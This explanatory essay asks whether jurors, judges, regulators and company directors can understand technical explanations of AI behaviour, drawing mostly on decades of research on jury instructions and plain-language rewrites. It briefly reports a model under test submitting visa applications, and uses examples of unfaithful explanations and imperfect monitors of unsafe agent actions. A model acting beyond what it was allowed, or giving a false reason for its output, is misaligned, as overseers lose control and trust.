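# Can lay decision-makers understand technical explanations of AI behavior?

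## Who must understand what, and how understanding is measured

A lay decision-maker must make a decision that depends on technical material they have not been trained in. Jurors have long had to do this with medicine, chemistry and statistics. Now jurors, judges, regulators, legislators and company directors also have to act on explanations of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does and why. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how well jurors understand what courts tell them, and researchers run similar tests with explanations of AI systems.

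One such decision is due within weeks. In December 2026 six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. By the January deadline, each company also aims to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for completing the audits, so a committee could meet before it has an audit to read. Directors who may never have trained a model will have to judge whether the controls on one are good enough, based on what auditors and the company's own safety team tell them.

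Government officials have to decide whether to hold a model back. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that in June 2026 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the Trump administration had approved. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cited a State Department spokesman who said that, in an incident at Anthropic, a model under test had submitted visa applications. The White House's AI task force took its first action after that incident. An official in this position has to work out whether the test setup failed to contain the model or whether the model would do the same thing after release, because the two call for different responses.

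Three bills before the US Congress would each create a regime of model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Legislators must therefore decide in advance what sort of test result should be enough to stop a release. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida had done so in June, and the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). If that charge goes to trial, a judge or jury will have to compare what OpenAI said about ChatGPT with how ChatGPT behaved. The judiciary's attempt to write rules for AI has meanwhile stalled, partly over how to define AI, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

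"Lay" here means without expertise in AI. A clinician or a road-safety manager may know far more than an engineer about the decision at hand and still not understand the engineer's chart.

### Predictions, internals and test scores

An AI explanation is an account, in text, numbers or a picture, of why an AI system produced an output or how it tends to behave. Many explanations concern a single prediction. For example, when a lender's model rejects an applicant, a feature importance method can list the factors that weighed most. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who hand over such a ranked list believing it is a transparent rationale. The people who must act on it want to know why one factor outranks another, how the prediction would change if somebody intervened, and whether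 the data are reliable under all conditions, but a bare ranking does not contain the answers. The scope of an explanation is the set of questions it contains enough information to answer. This scope is often much smaller than readers suppose.

Interpretability findings are research results about what goes on inside a model. A language model computes its answers through many layers of numbers, and researchers search those numbers for features, which are patterns of activity that track a concept such as a city or a flattering tone. They can then strengthen or weaken a feature and see whether the answer changes. A lay reader has nothing in ordinary life to check such a finding against. The term can also confuse readers, because Paterakis and colleagues use "interpretability" for the ability to present a model's behavior in terms people easily understand, and an interpretability finding can lack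 that quality entirely.

An evaluation result measures what a model does on a set of tests, such as its success rate or rate of unsafe actions. It need not include an explanation of the causes. The bills in Congress deal with results of this kind, and much of what the new auditors deliver will probably take the same form. The meaning of a single percentage, which looks like the easiest of all this material to read, depends on which tasks the testers chose, how many attempts they allowed, and whether they tested the version that the company later released.

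### Juries as a comparison

Before a jury decides, the judge gives jury instructions, which explain the law, including what the prosecution has to prove, how sure the jurors must be and what they must ignore. A pattern instruction is a standard text that a committee drafts for judges to reuse across trials. *Objective and subjective comprehension of jury instructions in criminal trials*, by McKimmie, Antrobus and Baguley, lists several purposes of instructions, among them explaining legal concepts, guiding jurors to a legally correct decision and counteracting bias, for instance from news coverage before the trial. Drafters also write for appeal court judges, because an error in the instructions is often the only ground for appealing a jury's verdict, and this makes the texts long and legalistic. Many people have therefore attempted plain-language rewrites, which are meant to keep the content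 while using simpler words, sentences and order. A company that nine states are suing over its safety claims may well be similarly tempted to write for lawyers when it describes its models.

Juries are worth studying here because they too must judge technical explanations without technical expertise. The American judge Learned Hand asked in 1901 how jurors could choose between two experts when the jurors' own lack of expertise was the reason for calling experts at all. Hans (2025) extends the problem to judges in *Juries Judging Science*, citing a finding that only 7.35% of US federal judges had majored in science or technology. Jury decisions are also binding, and can send someone to prison or make them pay damages. Courts repeat the task constantly, often with identical texts, so researchers have had decades to test it.

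Hans also offers a sensible standard for how much understanding is enough. Judges and jurors need to understand expert testimony only well enough to apply it to the facts of the case. The legal scholar Richard Lempert described a trade secrets trial in which the chemistry seemed to mystify the jurors. He still found their preferred verdicts eminently sensible, with one exception, because a fair result did not require a scientist's grasp of the evidence. By the same standard, a director needs to understand whatever the vote depends on, but need not know how a neural network learns.

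The comparison with jury instructions is imperfect. An instruction states a rule, and the judge's wording settles what that rule is for the trial, whereas an AI explanation states a finding that may be wrong, so the reader has to understand the uncertainty as well as the content. Scientific testimony is more similar in that respect. A committee can also polish a pattern instruction once and courts can use it for years, but an evaluation result describes one version of one model, so a careful rewrite of it is useful for less time.

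The largest difference is in resources. A regulator can hire staff and ask more questions later, which a juror usually cannot do. The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three bills, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and the US Commerce Department already has a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. But a regulator who cannot check the staff's analysis personally has to care about whom they answer to. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the center, nominally an independent division, had recently received a request to report informally to a White House office. Still, poor comprehension among jurors is weaker evidence about a well-staffed regulator than about a director who gets one afternoon with an auditor's report.

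### Five measures of understanding

Suppose a hospital director, deciding whether to install an AI assistant for patients, reads this invented sentence: "In testing, the assistant gave unsafe advice in 2 of every 100 conversations in which a user described medical symptoms." Researchers could test the director's understanding of it in at least five ways.

| Measure | The director's task | Answer that passes |
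|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Rate own understanding from 1 to 7 | A high rating |
| Paraphrase test | Restate the sentence in other words | "When they tried it out, about 2% of chats about symptoms included unsafe advice" |
| Multiple choice | Pick what the "100" counts: users, all conversations, or conversations about symptoms | Conversations about symptoms |
| Application test | Estimate how many of 10,000 similar conversations a month would include unsafe advice | About 200 |
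| Out-of-scope question | Say how often the advice is unsafe when the patient is a child | "Cannot tell" |

The director could easily rate the sentence 7, restate it accurately, pick the right option, and then guess that "a handful" of patients a month would get unsafe advice, after taking 2% to mean "hardly ever". A hurried nurse might write "sometimes unsafe", lose most of the points for the paraphrase, and still answer 200 patients without hesitation. Which of them understood the sentence depends on what they have to do with it.

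Self-reported understanding, meaning how well people say they understood, is the easiest measure to collect and the least reliable. Real jurors mostly report that they followed their instructions, while tests find far less comprehension. McKimmie and colleagues think the feeling of understanding still matters. They start from a theory of persuasion on which people put in only as much mental effort as they need to feel sufficiently confident. If so, a text that feels clear may lead readers to stop examining the evidence sooner. A rewrite that raises both felt and actual understanding might then have a drawback that would not show up in comprehension scores. This is a hypothesis about jurors, but it does not depend on the text being about law.

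The paraphrase test asks people to restate a text in their own words and awards points for its key elements. Charrow and Charrow developed it in 1979 for jury instructions, and critics have objected ever since that it measures memory. Presumably it also rewards people who write easily. Scoring can also be difficult. When McKimmie and colleagues asked Australian jurors what "beyond reasonable doubt" meant, Queensland had no generally accepted alternative wording to mark the answers against, so they had to sort the replies by standard of proof and decide which category counted as correct. An AI explanation at least has no centuries of case law behind its wording, but someone still has to decide in advance which elements are key, such as whether a restatement of the hospital sentence can pass if it omits "in testing".

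Multiple-choice questions avoid disputes over scoring, but they let readers guess. With three options, a reader who understood nothing will be right a third of the time, and scores on tests of jury instructions have often been at chance level. A score also depends as much on the wrong options as on the right one. If the alternatives in the table had been "nurses" and "hospitals", nearly everyone would have passed.

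In an application test, people must use the text correctly on a new case. In jury research, this can mean checking whether an instruction has its intended effect on verdicts. For example, if a judge tells jurors to ignore news coverage, those who understood the instruction should be swayed less by the coverage than those who did not, and researchers can compare both groups with people who saw no coverage. The argument for this design is that nobody can apply an instruction without understanding it. McKimmie and colleagues reply that application differs from comprehension, because other factors influence what people do with a text they have understood. In some experiments, jurors with instructions performed no better than jurors without any. That result alone doesn't show whether the jurors had not understood the instructions or had not relied on them.

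Another measure is the out-of-scope question, which the explanation shown cannot answer, so the right reply is "cannot tell". For example, the hospital sentence has no breakdown by age, but a reader asked about children may be tempted to answer "2%". Jury research describes a similar mistake, the omission error, in which jurors fill in something the instructions did not cover. Out-of-scope questions seem especially useful for testing AI explanations, which are often narrow in scope. A fair test must also include questions that the text does answer, because otherwise a reader could get full marks by replying "cannot tell" to everything.

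All of these measures have flaws. Baguley, Masser and McKimmie (2020), in *Re-evaluating how to measure jurors' comprehension and application of jury instructions*, concluded that existing tests make it difficult to know how well jurors comprehend instructions. A comprehension rate therefore means little unless one knows which test produced it, and a remedy that raises paraphrase scores may not help jurors apply the instructions.

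### Understanding, trust and faithfulness

A decision-maker can understand an explanation of a model without understanding the model itself. Understanding a model, in any sense useful to a decision-maker, means being able to predict roughly what it will do in situations the explanation did not describe. The hospital director who passes all five tests still has little idea what the assistant will say about a drug interaction.

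Trust is an attitude, so it can rise or fall without any change in understanding. Paterakis and colleagues define trustworthiness as a system's ability to be trusted by its user. By that definition, a fluent but mistaken explanation would make a system more trustworthy if users believed it. A regulator or a jury should want trust to match how much the system deserves.

Understanding also doesn't guarantee a good decision. Suppose a monitoring program catches 95% of an AI agent's unsafe actions and wrongly flags 1% of its safe ones, and a board member can restate both figures perfectly. If one action in 10,000 is unsafe, a million actions include 100 unsafe ones, and the program flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 safe ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred points to a real problem. The board member can't judge how worrying a flag is without the base rate, which is how common something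 is before anyone takes a test result or a match into account.

Unlike that example, many real decisions have no single correct answer for researchers to score against. Hans points out that a verdict depends on witnesses' credibility and the interpretation of facts as well as on the science. One workaround is to ask the presiding judge how he or she would have decided. Kalven and Zeisel found that judges and juries agreed in 78% of criminal trials. But judges can misread science too, so agreement shows only that the jury did about as well as a judge, the likely alternative, would have.

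The explanation itself may also be wrong. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually caused the model's output. Suppose a model that screens insurance claims flags one because of the claimant's postcode, but the explanation it gives is that receipts were missing. A claims manager could restate that reason, apply it to new claims and recognize every question outside its scope, yet still be misled about why the claim was flagged. The manager would get a perfect score on a comprehension test, because such tests only check the reader's understanding against the text. Catching the error requires checking the text against the model, for instance by supplying the missing receipts and seeing whether the model still flags the claim.

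## Laboratory tests of jury instructions and their plain-language versions

Experiments with jury instructions only have to test whether people understand the text, because an instruction cannot be unfaithful in the way that an AI explanation can. Researchers usually play the official instruction to some people and a rewrite to others. The better studies also include a group that hears no instructions.

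Juries existed before jury instructions did. Early American juries often decided questions of law as well as fact, and judges in seventeenth-century Connecticut apparently didn't instruct them on the law. *The “Kettleful of Law” in Real Jury Deliberations* (Diamond, Murphy and Rose, 2012) describes how instructions later became a way to control juries. In 1895 the US Supreme Court held that jurors had no right to decide legal questions, even in criminal cases. Appeal courts ordered new trials when judges misstated the law, so judges formed committees to draft wording they could safely reuse. A California committee published the first set of pattern instructions in 1938, and most states now have their own set.

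### Pattern instructions compared with no instructions

Jurors already know something about trials, so a test score alone doesn't show how much an instruction taught them. Strawn and Buchanan (1976) therefore gave the same test to 116 people summoned for jury service, only some of whom had watched a 25-minute video of Florida's criminal instructions. *Improving the Ability of Jurors to Comprehend and Apply Criminal Jury Instructions* (Severance and Loftus, 1982) reports that the instructed group still missed 27% of the items. On four of the nine main topics, including reasonable doubt, they did no better than the uninstructed group. Only half of the instructed group understood that a defendant need not present any evidence of innocence.

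Elwork, Sales and Alfini (1977) found that Michigan's pattern civil instructions on negligence had an even weaker effect. Volunteers watched a video of a personal injury trial and then heard the pattern instructions, a rewrite or no instructions. The pattern group scored no higher than the group that heard no instructions, while the rewrite group understood more.

Severance and Loftus showed an hour-long video of a burglary trial to 216 students who were registered voters. A third then heard no instructions, a third heard a general instruction about jurors' duties, and the rest heard that plus specific instructions on reasonable doubt, criminal intent and the defendant's earlier conviction. In a multiple-choice test, the three groups got 35.6%, 34.7% and 29.6% of the answers wrong, so the full set of instructions cut errors by six percentage points compared with no instructions. Diamond and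 colleagues mistakenly list these error rates as accuracy of roughly 30% to 36%, but the students got about two-thirds of the answers right.

The instruction about the earlier conviction is probably the hardest of these to obey. It allows jurors to use the conviction when deciding whether to believe the defendant's testimony, but not as evidence of guilt. Students who heard it got 52% of the questions about it wrong, the same as students who had heard nothing. In a later experiment with 216 more students and slightly clearer questions, the same wording cut errors from 47.3% to 34%. The test had only five questions on this instruction, so neither result is strong evidence on its own.

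### How much rewriting helped

Charrow and Charrow's *Making Legal Language Understandable* (1979) asked 35 people called for jury service in Maryland to listen to 14 of California's civil pattern instructions and explain each in their own words. Diamond and colleagues put the accuracy on essential terms at 54%. The Charrows identified the constructions that seemed to cause the trouble, rewrote the instructions without them and tested the new versions on 48 other people. Steele and Thornburg's *Jury Instructions* (1988) reports that comprehension improved by 35% overall, and by 93% for the instruction on agency, which concerns when one person is legally responsible for another's acts. These are presumably proportional gains, so a rise from 40% to 54% would count as 35%. Comprehension also improved for some of the conceptually hardest instructions, which counts against lawyers' common objection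 that the law itself confuses people.

Elwork, Sales and Alfini later rewrote one set of jury instructions twice. They recruited 314 paid volunteers from voter lists in Lincoln, Nebraska, gave them a summary of a case, and showed them a video of a judge reading either the pattern instructions or a rewrite. An examiner then questioned each person aloud. In an attempted murder case with an insanity defense and several lesser charges, volunteers answered 51% of the 89 questions correctly after the pattern instructions, 66% after the first rewrite and 80% after the second. In a simpler burglary case, a single rewrite raised the figure from 65% to 80%, and the team lacked the time and money for another.

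The second rewrite of the murder instructions improved comprehension almost as much as the first, even though specialists in clear instructions had written the first. Evidently, drafters cannot tell from reading a text what its audience will misunderstand. An AI company could test a summary of its safety evaluations in the same way before giving it to a board, by questioning a few dozen readers and revising whatever they misread.

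The same researchers also tested people who had deliberated. Eighteen mock juries watched videotaped trials and reached verdicts, half using pattern instructions and half using rewrites. The researchers then questioned two or three jurors from each jury. Jurors who had used the pattern instructions answered 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 78% for those who had used the rewrites. This is the largest gap in these experiments, though it is based on at most 27 people in each group. It suggests that discussion among jurors doesn't reliably make up for instructions that none of them has understood.

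Steele and Thornburg, both law professors, wanted to know whether lawyers with no training in linguistics could rewrite jury instructions in plain language. They chose five Texas pattern instructions and revised them over many drafts. Their 60 subjects were people called for jury service in Dallas who had not yet served on a jury. Each subject heard a tape with some instructions in the original wording and some rewritten, but never both versions of the same one. After each instruction, the subjects explained aloud what they thought the judge meant.

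Steele and Thornburg listed the legally significant elements of each instruction. They scored an element 1 if the person restated it correctly, −1 if the person restated it incorrectly, and 0 if the person did not mention it. The table gives the percentage of elements in each category, first for the pattern version and then for the rewrite.

| Instruction | Correct | Incorrect | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
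| New and independent cause | 5.83 → 29.67 | 1.67 → 1.00 | 92.50 → 69.33 |
| Accomplice testimony | 9.30 → 19.76 | 0.44 → 1.07 | 90.26 → 79.17 |
| Negligence | 19.49 → 35.28 | 1.54 → 0.00 | 78.97 → 64.72 |
| Proximate cause | 14.55 → 23.33 | 0.91 → 0.77 | 84.55 → 75.90 |
| Presumption of innocence | 17.37 → 23.33 | 3.86 → 0.61 | 78.77 → 76.06 |
| All five | 12.85 → 23.59 | 1.50 → 0.75 | 85.66 → 75.67 |

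The article's text gives the overall figure for the rewrites as 24.59% and the proportional gain as 91%, but its table gives the overall figure as 23.59%. The table must be right, because only its figure adds up to 100% with the other two categories. That makes the gain 84%.

Subjects very rarely said anything false, but they left things out, and Steele and Thornburg took an omission to mean that the subject had not understood. That seems too harsh, because the subjects heard each instruction only once, without the context of a trial, and many complained about the single hearing. Someone could understand the long instruction on accomplices and then recall only two of its points. Some subjects remembered that there had been five things but not what all five were. So the low scores partly measure memory, and some of the improvement may come from the rewrites being easier to remember. But a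 juror who has to decide without a written copy needs to remember the rule as well as understand it, so that improvement would still be useful.

Severance and Loftus tested comprehension and application separately. In their second experiment, students heard either no instructions, the pattern instructions, or revised versions that two legal experts had checked. The comprehension error rate was 29.3% with no instructions, 24.3% with the pattern instructions and 20.3% with the revised versions. The difference between the pattern and revised versions was not statistically significant.

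In the application test, students read ten short scenarios and judged whether a proposed legal conclusion was right. In one scenario, a man was accused of stealing a car, and the proposed conclusion was that he had to prove he was somewhere else. That conclusion is wrong because the burden of proof is on the prosecution. Students with no instructions judged 56% of the scenarios correctly, compared with 61% for those given the pattern instructions and 68% for those given the revised ones, and this time the advantage of the revised versions was significant. A student who guessed would get about half right, so even the best group had learned only part of what the instructions were meant to teach.

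Verdicts also differed. In each condition, 36 students deliberated. Fourteen voted guilty with no instructions, six with the pattern instructions and one with the revised instructions. However, the students deliberated in groups of six and influenced one another. All six guilty votes in the pattern condition came from one group, and 12 of the 14 in the uninstructed condition came from two groups. With only six groups per condition, one persuasive student could account for much of the difference.

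### Wording that causes trouble

California's old instruction on faulty memory contained the lines "Failure of recollection is common. Innocent misrecollection is not uncommon." In 2003 the state replaced them with "People often forget things or make mistakes in what they remember." The new version is much easier to understand even though it is one word longer.

The linguist Janet Randall analyzes the old lines in two papers, *Tackling “Legalese”* (2014) and *How Just Is Justice?* (2019). The lines contain no legal terms, but four of their ten words are negative: "failure", "misrecollection", "not" and "uncommon". The last two form a double negative, so a listener has to work out that "not uncommon" means "fairly common" while the judge keeps reading.

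The old lines also depend on nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs, such as "failure" from "fail", "recollection" from "recollect" and "misrecollection" from "misrecollect". A verb normally comes with a subject, and often an object, but a noun can do without either. The old lines omit who fails to recollect and what they have forgotten, so listeners have to fill that in. The new version has "people" who "forget things", and a child would know all its main words.

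The new version dropped the word "innocent," which conveyed that a witness can misremember without lying. That is the main reason for telling jurors about memory, and "mistakes" conveys it more weakly. The example is small, but anyone who rewrites a technical text has to decide whether each awkward word adds meaning that should be kept.

Passive verbs cause a related difficulty. Another part of the old California instruction began with "Whether a discrepancy pertains to an important matter" and ended with "should be considered by you". The rewrite opens with "You should consider", so jurors know from the start that they have a task. Many passives also leave out who is acting, which can be essential information in law. The Texas instruction on new and independent cause referred to an event "not reasonably foreseeable" without specifying who should have been able to foresee it.

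Misplaced and interrupting phrases make listeners hold half of a thought in memory while they process something else. The Massachusetts definition of "preponderance of the evidence", the standard of proof in most civil cases, inserts "when considered and compared with any opposed to it" before explaining what such evidence does. It then describes the evidence as having more convincing force, but never completes the comparison. Another California instruction warned against "any insinuation suggested by a question asked a witness", which would be easier to follow with "that is" or "that was" restored before "suggested" and "asked". Washington's definition of acting with knowledge used "or" five times to try to cover every situation. Severance and Loftus calculated that spelling out all the combinations would take 24 separate versions.

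Instructions can be hard to follow if they are poorly organized, even when every sentence is clear. The Texas instruction on the presumption of innocence explained the burden of proof in two places, with a passage about disregarding the defendant's arrest in between. Steele and Thornburg brought the two parts together. They also began several rewrites with an introductory sentence, such as "An event often has many causes", and numbered the points where they could.

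Familiar-looking words can be a worse problem than unfamiliar ones. In a study of people who had served on juries, more than half thought "preponderance of the evidence" meant pondering the evidence slowly and carefully or looking at exhibits in the jury room. Those jurors would have had no reason to ask for help. Many AI terms carry the same risk. A director could apply the everyday meaning of "hallucination", "alignment" or "feature" without noticing the mistake.

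It is less clear how much each of these features reduces comprehension on its own. Randall found that people understood Massachusetts instructions less well when the instructions had more passives and legal terms, but the correlation of −0.7 came from only six instructions and could easily have arisen by chance. The experiments with rewritten instructions can't separate the effects either, because the drafters changed vocabulary, sentence structure and order all at once.

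Sometimes the researchers changed the content as well as the wording. In their first experiment, Severance and Loftus found that 29% of students doubted whether anyone could ever prove a mental state such as intent beyond a reasonable doubt. The pattern instruction did not address this, so their revision added a sentence explaining that it is possible. Randall's team likewise told listeners to decide for the defendant if the evidence is equally strong on both sides, which the Massachusetts original had not spelled out. These are good additions, but part of the benefit credited to plain language therefore comes from telling people something new.

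### Small gains and difficult concepts

Later experiments found smaller improvements. Randall's team first tested 58 Northeastern University students, half of whom heard six current Massachusetts instructions and half plain-English versions. *Improving Jury Instructions* (Randall, Xu and colleagues, 2017) reports that the rewrites raised correct answers on a true-or-false test from 77% to 84%. The improvement looks larger on the stricter measure in Randall's 2014 paper, where the share of questions that at least 90% of the students answered correctly rose from 30% to 52%.

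With 214 students, some of whom could also read the text as they listened, the gain shrank to 2.5 percentage points, from 84.9% to 87.4%. Of the six instructions, only the two with the most passives and legal terms showed a significant improvement. Randall attributes the smaller gain to a ceiling effect: students are used to listening to lectures and had understood most of the original wording.

She then repeated the test online with 389 adults whose education was closer to that of Massachusetts jurors, nearly half of whom have not gone beyond high school. The rewrites raised scores from 67% to 79% among those who only listened, and from 80% to 85% among those who also had the text. These scores include lucky guesses. If people guessed on every true-or-false question they could not answer, the online listeners knew about 34% of the answers with the old wording and 58% with the new. By this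 estimate, plain language helped them a great deal, but they still missed more than 40% of the content.

A company director or a lawyer at a regulator is probably more like the students than the online participants, because both are practiced at reading dense prose. Simpler sentences in AI explanations may do little for such readers, who are more likely to struggle with the ideas. The online results are the better guide for a jury or the general public, and they support rewriting much more strongly.

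The most serious challenge to plain language comes from Baguley, McKimmie and Masser (2017), who pooled data from 75 published studies. According to Palo Alto University's *Finding a Balance Between Simple and Complex is Key for Jury Instructions*, they collected 121 instructions that researchers had given to a total of 12,184 people, 72% of them university students. They rated each instruction for the difficulty of its language, the difficulty of its concepts, its length and the proportion of supplementary material around the key principles, and noted whether people received it in writing.

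Baguley and her colleagues did not have comparable comprehension scores, so they looked at verdicts. Some instructions mostly describe what would justify a conviction, while others mostly describe what would justify an acquittal. If people understand and apply an instruction, their verdicts should lean the same way. The researchers found this pattern when the concepts were simpler and when there was less supplementary material. Simpler language, shorter text and written instructions made no such difference.

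Their evidence is indirect, since some people may have understood an instruction but rejected it as unjust. The 121 instructions also came from different studies with different cases, so other differences between the studies could have hidden an effect of language. Severance and Loftus held the case constant and did find that their revisions helped people apply the law. Steele and Thornburg report that people in the 1977 experiment by Elwork, Sales and Alfini also made fewer errors in applying the rewritten instructions, but Severance and Loftus saw no evidence of an improvement in that experiment.

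These findings may be compatible, because plain-language rewrites may work mainly when they explain the concept. The most successful Texas rewrite, for new and independent cause, replaced long words with short ones, but it also began by telling jurors that events often have many causes, which they needed to know to understand the rest. The extra sentence about proving intent corrected a misconception. If so, a study that separates language from concepts should find that the concepts matter more, which is roughly what Baguley and her colleagues found.

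The same distinction applies to AI evaluations. A false-alarm rate is easy to state in plain words, but even simpler wording won't help a board member who has never come across base rates.

The pooled study also found that shorter instructions were associated with more punitive verdicts, whichever way their content leaned. Baguley and her colleagues suggest that people may feel less doubt when they have less to consider. If so, a one-page summary of an AI audit might make its readers more confident without making them better informed. None of these studies directly tested whether shorter instructions reduce doubt, so the explanation remains a guess even for juries.

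Recent evidence also suggests that people can give right answers for wrong reasons. Grixoni and Demir (2025), in *Reading or Listening Between the Lines*, gave Utah's plain-language instructions to 60 participants from undergraduate courses and asked them to explain their choices in a set of scenarios. Correct answers did not always come with correct interpretations, so a multiple-choice test would have recorded some participants as understanding when they had not. Participants also struggled to combine and apply the instructions when a scenario was less straightforward.

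### Two audiences

By 1982 there was good evidence that jurors misunderstood pattern instructions and that rewriting could help, but most courts carried on as before. The main reason is that drafters also write for the courts of appeal. In *Towards Clearer Jury Instructions*, Gibbons also blames this second audience for the complexity of the instructions.

Appeal courts may order a new trial when a judge misstates the law, but they usually let the verdict stand when a jury misunderstands a correct statement of it. In *Whited v. Powell* (1956), a Texas case about a car crash, the jury had to decide whether the driver could have avoided the collision by taking ordinary care. One juror told the others that answering yes would make the boy "the same as a murderer", and another juror changed his vote as a result. The Texas Supreme Court accepted that the jury had misread the question but refused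 a new trial, partly because few verdicts would stand if misunderstandings were enough to overturn them. It also acknowledged that clarity for the jury had "occupied a subordinate role" when courts drafted such questions.

Judges can be found in error for trying to clarify an instruction. In *Teaney v. City of St. Joseph* (1977), a Missouri jury sent a note asking, in effect, whether the plaintiff had to prove all the elements of a claim or only some. The judge replied that the word "and" connected them and referred the jury to the instruction on burden of proof. All the parties agreed that this was accurate. The appeal court still held that the judge erred by elaborating on a pattern instruction, because "such instructions do not require further clarification or amplification", although the jury's note was fairly strong evidence that this instruction did.

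The US Supreme Court had taken the opposite view in 1946, when it held that a trial judge should clear up a jury's stated difficulties "with concrete accuracy". But many trial judges evidently preferred to be safe. Severance and Loftus collected the written questions that juries sent to 19 judges in King County, Washington, over one year. Of the 405 juries, 99 sent at least one question. One jury, split 11 to 1, explained that one member needed a better definition of intent, and the judge replied, "Please read the instructions again." Judges gave this kind of answer to most requests to clarify an instruction.

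Rewording also carries some legal risk. In another 1977 case, a Washington court reversed a conviction because the trial judge had added a sentence to the reasonable doubt instruction, telling jurors to ignore doubts not based on the evidence or the lack of it. Many states also forbid judges to comment on the evidence, which can rule out natural phrasing. A Texas judge once told jurors that handling stolen lumber in a way that would throw its owner off guard amounted to concealing it. Steele and Thornburg thought the instruction was correct and fairly easy to understand, but the appeals court held that it was an improper comment on the evidence. They wrote a mock version to show what the rule would require, a single sentence full of "if he did" and "if any".

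Lawyers have their own reasons not to rewrite jury instructions. Rewriting takes hours that they must bill to a client or absorb. Some believe that a confused jury favors their side, although Steele and Thornburg found no study showing that confusion systematically helps anyone. Others don't see the problem because they understand the instructions themselves.

This precision may not have achieved its purpose. Illinois made its pattern instructions mandatory in 1971. Nieland (1978) examined 2,049 decisions of the state's supreme court from 1956 to 1973 and found that pattern instructions had no reliable effect on the number of appeals, how often appellants complained about instructions, or how often the court ordered a retrial. Other data from Illinois, Arkansas and New York suggest that pattern instructions may have reduced reversals for misstating the law.

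California's experience suggests that the fear of appeals was exaggerated, at least for civil cases. In 1996 a state commission called some jury instructions "simply impenetrable to the ordinary juror", and the following year the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, set up a task force to rewrite them. The new civil instructions came into use in 2003. Ten years later, an official responsible for them told Randall that there had been fewer than five reversals, all over the underlying law rather than the plain language. But those instructions had the Judicial Council's authority behind them. A trial judge who rewrites a pattern instruction alone, or a lawyer who proposes a rewrite, doesn't have that protection.

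## Experiments with other aids for jurors

A judge who is afraid to reword a pattern instruction can still give jurors a copy, read it to them earlier in the trial or let them take notes. The Scottish Government's *Methods of conveying information to jurors* (2018) reviews the experiments on such aids. It mainly concludes that some aids help jurors remember what they heard while others help them apply the law to the case, so courts would do best to combine them.

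### Written copies

Even simple jury instructions, called directions in British and Australian courts, run to several pages. Jurors who only hear them have to remember the early parts while the judge reads the rest. With a written copy, jurors don't have to rely on memory and can check a disputed point later.

In *Are Juries Fair?* (2010), a study for the UK Ministry of Justice, Cheryl Thomas tested whether a written summary helps jurors understand a judge's directions. At Winchester Crown Court, 243 people called for jury service watched a one-hour filmed trial and deliberated for up to 20 minutes. The judge had told them to decide two questions about self-defense: whether the defendant believed he needed to defend himself, and whether he used reasonable force. Counsel's *The right direction* describes the test as picking out these two questions from several plausible alternatives. Among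 jurors who only heard the directions, 31% identified both, compared with 48% of those who also received a one-page written summary.

The summary was less helpful to the jurors who understood least. The share who identified neither question fell only from 21% to 16%, according to Solicitors Journal's *Young people the best at understanding judges*, so most of the gain seems to have come from jurors who would otherwise have identified only one. Few of them would have asked for help, since almost 70% had called the judge's direction easy to understand, according to a news report archived by News Sniffer.

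Picking out the judge's questions is close to a memory test. A juror could remember that the force had to be reasonable and still not know whether a particular punch was reasonable. Ede and Goodman-Delahunty (2013) tested both abilities with 183 Australian adults, who watched an hour-long filmed trial with either a written summary, a list of questions leading to a verdict, or no aid. The Scottish Government review reports that the written summary improved answers to simple true-or-false questions about the law, but made no significant difference to harder questions that required applying it. The question list improved answers to the harder questions but not the simple ones. Participants did not deliberate and could guess answers, but this is the clearest evidence that remembering the law and applying it need different aids.

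Giving jurors a written copy of their instructions may help their memory as much as rewriting the instructions, and it costs much less. In the online experiment by Randall (2019), letting people read the old wording as they listened raised scores about as much as rewriting it did, and doing both helped a little more.

Heuer and Penrod found no such benefit in real trials. Twenty-nine Wisconsin judges randomly chose which of 67 trials would give jurors written instructions, and jurors with a copy understood the law no better than those without one. But jurors could take home the questionnaire that measured their understanding, and on average they completed it about two days after the trial, a delay that could have hidden an improvement.

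### Lists of questions leading to a verdict

A question list breaks the law into mostly factual questions, in an order that leads to a legally justified verdict. English judges call it a "route to verdict", and Australian and New Zealand judges call it a "question trail". In a self-defense case, the first question might be whether the jurors are sure that the defendant threw the punch, with an instruction to acquit if they are not. The order of the questions already contains the legal test, so jurors have less need to assemble it themselves.

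The early evidence that question lists help jurors was very thin. Strawn and colleagues (1977) reported on one criminal case that Strawn, a judge, had to try twice. The first jury could not agree and left "angry with one another and confused". At the retrial he used a question list, and the jury reached a verdict and spoke well of the list. However, the jurors were different, and the lawyers could learn from the first trial. A jury can also agree on a verdict without understanding the law.

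Later studies were far larger. *Asking the right questions* (Spivak, 2017) compared standard, plain-language, checklist and "fact-based" directions in a simulated trial with 1,007 adults called for jury service in Victoria, Australia. Fact-based directions put the legal concepts into a written series of questions about the facts of the case. People who received them did better on true-or-false application questions than any other group, and their lead was especially large after deliberation.

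*The Impact of Fact‐Based Instructions on Juror Application of the Law* (Spivak, Ogloff and colleagues, 2020) tested people who had served in real trials. It compared 287 jurors in New Zealand, where judges used fact-based directions, with 176 in Australia, where judges used standard directions. The New Zealand jurors were better at applying legal concepts to new scenarios but not significantly better at recalling or recognizing them, which matches Ede and Goodman-Delahunty's result. The researchers controlled for education, trial length and other factors, but they could not randomly assign jurors to a country.

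Better application should eventually lead to better verdicts, but this is harder to show. Trood, Spivak and Ogloff found that fact-based instructions did not make juries agree with the judge more often. However, jurors' understanding was rated higher with these instructions, and higher ratings were associated with more agreement, so the instructions may have an indirect benefit too small for the study to detect.

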